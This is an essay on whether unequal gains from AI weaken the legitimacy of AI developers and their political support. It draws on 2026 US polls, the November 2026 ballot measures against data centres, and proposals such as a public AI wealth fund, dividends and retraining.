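An AI health service that gives some people less than they deserve may be unjust but still legitimate. If an elected government lawfully offers a new treatment in cities two years before it reaches villages, a villager can call this unjust and campaign against it, and still accept that the government had the right to decide. If a company secretly builds a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone, its plan to share the profits equally may be fair, but the project is illegitimate because nobody gave the company the right to take that risk.

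Judgements about legitimacy and justice often apply to different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Rawls, legitimacy mainly concerns political institutions, whereas justice concerns all of a society's social and economic institutions. An AI regulator could therefore have the right to make rules in a country whose health system is deeply unfair.

How a gap came about also matters. Parfit describes egalitarians who think inequality is unjust only if it involves wrongdoing. They would not call a ten-year wait for a treatment unjust if nobody could have made enough doses sooner, but they might if the manufacturer held back supply to keep the price high.

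Unequal gains can still weaken the right to decide. If a developer puts people at risk without their consent and then gives them nothing, it can't even claim that the risk was in their interest. If the winners use longer lives or better AI to keep everyone else from challenging them, the process loses the accountability that made it legitimate.

A developer may also have won acceptance by promising to share the benefits of AI. Dennis and colleagues note that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that Google DeepMind's mission includes making sure AI benefits everyone. If governments tolerated the risks of AI development because of such promises, a company that kept the gains for its richest customers would lose that justification, even if it broke no law.

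## Whether perceived unfairness weakens political support

A company can keep most of the gains from AI for its richest customers and still be popular. The people who miss out may not know it, or they may blame somebody else. A philosopher may conclude that the company has lost its right to proceed, but it loses public acceptance only if people see the unfairness and react to it. For unequal gains to weaken political support and change policy, five things have to happen:

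1. People notice that the gains are unequal.
2. They think this is unfair.
3. They blame AI companies or public bodies for it.
4. They support those companies or bodies less.
5. Voters or politicians change policy.

Even if each step is likely, few people may take all of them. Suppose 64 of every 100 people expect unequal gains, and two-thirds of them, about 43, think this is unfair. If half of those 43, about 21, blame AI companies, and half of those 21 withdraw their support, the companies lose the support of about 11 people in 100.

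### What people expect

Most Americans expect the gains to be unequal. In a May poll of 1,549 adult citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 64% thought AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone, according to AllMind AI's *Most Americans say AI development is moving too fast*. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports that they expected high earners and big technology companies to gain and low-paid workers to lose. Axios and the research firm CivicScience surveyed over 7,300 adults in October, and Berkowitz (2026) writes in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs.

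These are largely expectations, because most people report no effect on their own finances. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 63% said AI companies had made no difference to their finances, 25% said the companies had made them worse off, and 12% said better off.

In the same survey, more people were at least somewhat excited about what AI could do for healthcare (57%) and scientific research (61%) than for productivity at work (50%). But Verasight did not ask respondents who they thought would get any new treatments.

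Unequal gains in health and learning may also be harder to notice than a technology company's share price, which everyone can see. A man who can't afford a new drug may not know that AI helped to find it, so he will blame the drug company or his insurer. A student whose classmate has a better AI tutor may see only that the classmate gets better marks.

### Unfair or just unwelcome

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. When asked who should own the machines, more people chose an equal share for every citizen than any other answer. Even more wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democratic voters to favour private ownership, but more Trump voters preferred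 broad sharing than private ownership.

This suggests that many people would object to a few owners taking everything. It is weaker evidence of how people would react to milder inequality, such as a drug that reaches rich patients five years before poor ones.

The most direct evidence that unfairness affects support is a survey of more than 2,000 American adults by DealMaker, a company that sells technology for raising money from ordinary investors. *Most Americans want retail investors to share in AI gains* (Randall, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI would worsen inequality, and 58% said AI's contribution to inequality was already affecting their opinion of the leading AI companies. DealMaker has an interest in these results because it would gain if more ordinary investors could buy shares in private companies.

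The 58% would be weak evidence even from a neutral pollster. People often can't tell why they hold an opinion, and someone who disliked OpenAI because of job losses could easily agree that inequality was part of the reason. In another result, 36% said they would invest in OpenAI before its public offering if they could, so some of them may object more to being excluded from the gains than to insiders getting rich.

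Other worries about AI are easier to find in polls than unfairness. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September and had a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

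According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about 8 in 10 respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. The published results also cover the environment, the economy, innovation and competition with China, but not sharing the gains from AI, so we can't tell from the poll how respondents would have ranked it.

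Other polls also found fear of losing control. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development, not stop it. In the Verasight survey, 46% were very concerned about AI that humans can't control and 47% about job losses. A person with either fear might want to slow AI down even if everyone gained equally.

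The worry about jobs is harder to separate from unfairness. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway around the clock. If they replaced him, he would lose his job no matter who received the profits, but he might also think it unfair that someone else got rich from it. A pollster who records only that he is worried about his job can't tell how much of that worry is about unfairness.

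### Who gets the blame

People who think the gains are unfair can blame AI companies, employers, drug companies or the government. Verasight asked whether each of several industries did more good than harm.

| Industry | More good than harm | About equal | More harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and financial institutions | 38% | 42% | 20% |
| Pharmaceutical companies | 35% | 34% | 31% |
| AI companies | 27% | 37% | 37% |
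| Oil and gas companies | 25% | 34% | 40% |
| Social media companies | 16% | 33% | 51% |

AI companies' reputation is about as bad as the oil industry's, though much better than social media companies'. In a Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the main purpose of regulations proposed by AI companies was to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought it was to protect the public.

But people blame politicians more than AI companies for their own financial problems. Fifty-eight percent said President Trump's policies had made them worse off, 42% said the same of Democrats in Congress, and 25% said it of AI companies. If an AI service or a new drug costs too much, many voters may blame whoever is in power, regardless of what the company did.

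Adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to say AI companies had made them worse off (30% compared with 20%). This could be because AI has affected entry-level jobs more than other jobs, or because young people have followed news about AI more closely.

### Has support fallen?

Gallup (2026) found that Americans have become more negative about AI over the past year, but results from Pew Research Center (2026) and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) are less clear. The table compares all three.

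| Pollster | View of AI | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Gallup, ages 18–29 | Does more harm than good | 36% (2025) | 47% |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (2025) | 52% |
| Rutgers, Democrats | Confident that AI acts in the public interest | 56% (late 2024) | 44% |
| Rutgers, Republicans | Confident that AI acts in the public interest | 45% (late 2024) | 56% |

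Gallup's eight-point rise is large, but Pew's two-point change could be chance. The two polls also asked different questions. A person may decide that AI does more harm than good without feeling more worried than last year, especially if she was already worried.

The Rutgers figures are the hardest to explain by unfairness. Overall confidence in AI barely changed and is now 46%, but Republicans' confidence rose by 11 points and overtook Democrats'. If unequal gains had made people lose confidence, Republicans' confidence should not have risen. Both groups had seen much the same technology, but a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. Many people may therefore be taking their views on AI from politicians they already support.

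Liberals and conservatives have also diverged over whether they worry that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

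Semafor reports that only 27% of Americans in the Gallup survey trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Yet 76% of respondents in Verasight's poll used AI tools at least occasionally, so a developer's sales are a poor guide to whether people accept its power.

### How to test the link

To find out whether unfairness lowers support, researchers would have to vary only how fair the gains look. They could tell one randomly chosen group that an AI-designed cancer drug will reach everyone in the same year, and another that rich patients will get it ten years before poor ones. Both groups would then rate the developer and the drug regulator, and say whether they wanted tighter limits on AI. The difference between the groups' answers would show how unequal access affects the views people report in a survey.

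None of these polls did this for health, learning or money. Verasight ran a randomised test, but it varied only whether people learned the name of a bill's sponsor.

A better experiment would also vary the reason for the delay. People may react differently to a company that restricts supply to keep its price high than to one that can't make enough doses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support for a policy that about two-thirds of people favor, researchers would need roughly 1,400 people in each group.

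Research on the police and courts suggests that how an authority makes a decision can matter more than who benefits. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and about half of them again a year later. Those who felt that officers or judges had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate, and feeling fairly treated mattered more than getting the result they wanted.

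If people judge AI in the same way, a developer might lose less support by restricting a medical model under published criteria, with a right of appeal, than by giving it to a secret list of partners. But Tyler did not randomly assign fair treatment, so people who already respected the police may have been more likely to describe their treatment as fair. His subjects had also met the officers they were judging, whereas most people will never deal with anyone who decides on access to AI.

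### The votes of November 2026

Votes are better evidence of political support than poll answers because votes have consequences. On 3 November, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

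The votes followed months of opposition. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 49% opposed a data centre in their area. By June, more people supported than opposed a halt to construction, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*.

These disputes involve a kind of unfairness, since a town bears the burdens of a data centre while most of the gains go elsewhere. But Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained mainly about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A household that pays $15 a month more for electricity would still have a complaint even if AI models were free and new drugs reached rich and poor at the same time.

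The places that voted were also not a random sample of the country, because campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where people already dislike a project. The results show that local anger can change local policy, but not that Americans in general have turned against AI.

The congressional elections on the same day, in which Democrats won both houses, are harder to interpret because people choose a member of Congress for many reasons. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes how candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also notes that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour stronger safety rules did well. Congress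 is now much more likely to pass strong AI legislation, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

Politicians may therefore act on AI even if few people voted because of it. Neither party seems to have had a clear lead on the issue before the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A party that found a popular approach to AI could win over some of that last group.

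### Do regulators gain when companies lose trust?

Anger at companies might increase support for the public bodies that regulate them. Verasight's survey took place in June, while a government order kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. In the dispute over whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents trusted the government more to decide, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% did not know enough to have an opinion. In such disputes generally, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 15% wanted the companies to.

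Party loyalty doesn't explain this result well. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say, even though a Republican administration was in charge. Voters also seem to fear companies more than they fear the state, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports another Fox News poll, in which 77% of voters thought it at least very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation.

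But people can want regulation without trusting the regulator. Fathom (2025) found that only 35% of Americans trusted the federal government to govern AI effectively, while 50% trusted technology companies and 56% trusted independent experts. This need not conflict with Verasight's result, because Verasight asked people to choose between the government and the companies, whereas Fathom asked how much they trusted each. A voter who expects both to do badly may still prefer the government because she can vote it out.

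Regulators could also lose support if people expected them to act and they didn't. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) reported that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for the loss of whole industries. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. One who disapproved, a science teacher in Utah, complained that his administration was letting companies do whatever they wanted.

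### Giving the public half the stock

The most ambitious proposal for sharing the gains is left-wing senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half the stock of the largest American AI companies. *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* quotes him describing it as "a one time 50% tax, not on profits, but on stock".

The idea of a public stake also has supporters in the industry. In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that companies above a certain value contribute stock worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a fund for all adult Americans (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*). At that rate, a company would need about 20 years to contribute as much stock as Sanders's bill would require at once.

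In June, Verasight asked people whether they supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the public. Half the sample read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 69% of them supported it. The other half read that Sanders had, and 64% supported it. With about 850 people in each half, the five-point difference could be due to chance. Among Republicans, support was 59% without his name and 48% with it.

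These figures are high for such a radical idea, but the question made it easy to say yes. People could not answer "don't know", and Verasight gave them no arguments against the bill. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) mentions the objections that the bill would violate property rights and discourage investment. Verasight also called the plan a transfer, while Sanders calls it a tax and RealClearPolling describes it as a seizure. A poll that called it a seizure might find much less support.

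Support for the bill was about the same across income and education groups. If people backed it mainly because they felt left behind, support would probably be higher among the poor. Better-off supporters may think a public share is fair, or they may just like the idea of free stock.

### Which remedies people prefer

The largest survey of remedies is *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), a group whose founders describe themselves as liberals and progressives. It covers 79 economic policies, from wage insurance to a public wealth fund. Blue Rose Research ran the survey, which gave people short arguments for and against a policy and then made them choose a side.

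CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favour minus the percentage against. Respondents could not answer "undecided", so a policy with net support of +40 has 70% in favour and 30% against. The twelve most popular policies all reached at least +40. Of the 79 policies, 61 had more supporters than opponents, and 48 had net support of at least +15, meaning at least 57.5% in favour.

The most popular policies helped workers, for example by retraining people or compensating those whose jobs AI replaces. People also liked policies that took money from corporations and the wealthy to support workers and families, and those that made AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. New kinds of taxation and public ownership were less popular, perhaps because they were less familiar.

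The opposing arguments make this a tougher test than Verasight's stock question, but a one-sentence argument against a policy is much weaker than months of hostile advertising. CSAIP also warns that popular policies may not be effective. Retraining is popular, for example, but Ramamurti points out that such programmes don't have the best record. They would help even less if there were fewer private-sector jobs to retrain for.

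Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether they work or not, tends to poll worse than help with finding work. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, asked voters about taxing AI companies to pay for four programmes. In an older poll, Gallup asked about a guaranteed income only for workers who lose their jobs because of AI.

| Proposal | Pollster | Support |
|---|---|---|
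| AI tax to pay for job training | Data for Progress | 74% |
| AI tax to pay for new jobs | Data for Progress | 74% |
| AI tax to pay for more unemployment insurance | Data for Progress | 70% |
| AI tax to pay for a universal basic income | Data for Progress | 59% |
| Guaranteed income for workers displaced by AI | Gallup | 48% |

Basic income still has majority support in the newer poll, so it is weak only by comparison. In Blue Rose's survey about a world without paid work, most groups preferred a guaranteed job, although consistent Democratic voters leaned more towards basic income. Ramamurti thinks this is because people see work as a source of dignity and purpose. Fortune (2026) reports a similar result from a Milken Institute and Harris poll, in which workers wanted help moving to new jobs more than a cheque.

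By contrast, when Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let people choose any number of policies from a list, the most popular, at 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay the public a dividend. Retraining followed at 37.3%. People may see a dividend as their share of something they partly own, and a basic income as a government handout, even if both pay the same amount.

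### Sharing money and sharing access

Most of these remedies would distribute money, but people with more money may still be unable to use the best AI models or get the newest treatments. In April OpenAI published policy ideas that included a public wealth fund and universal access to AI, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, public wealth fund*. A government could adopt either without the other.

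Suppose the companies covered by Sanders's bill are worth $4 trillion and pay 2% of that in dividends each year. The public's half would bring in $40 billion, or about $150 for each of America's 265 million adults. That would buy less than half a month's supply of a weight-loss drug that costs $350 a month. If the government instead spent the $40 billion on the drug at that price, it could treat about 9.5 million people for a year. This would do much more for patients' health than a dividend would, but everyone else would get nothing.

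A dividend also does nothing about the permission barrier, and it would help little with the effort barrier unless it was large enough for people to work fewer night shifts. Free access to AI models, by contrast, could help a truck driver understand his blood test, but it won't replace his wages.

Some popular safety rules could make access less equal. In Verasight's June survey, 81% wanted the government to be able to block the release of a risky AI system, and 89% wanted independent experts to review the most powerful systems before release. Under such rules, a government could let approved organisations use a model months before everyone else.
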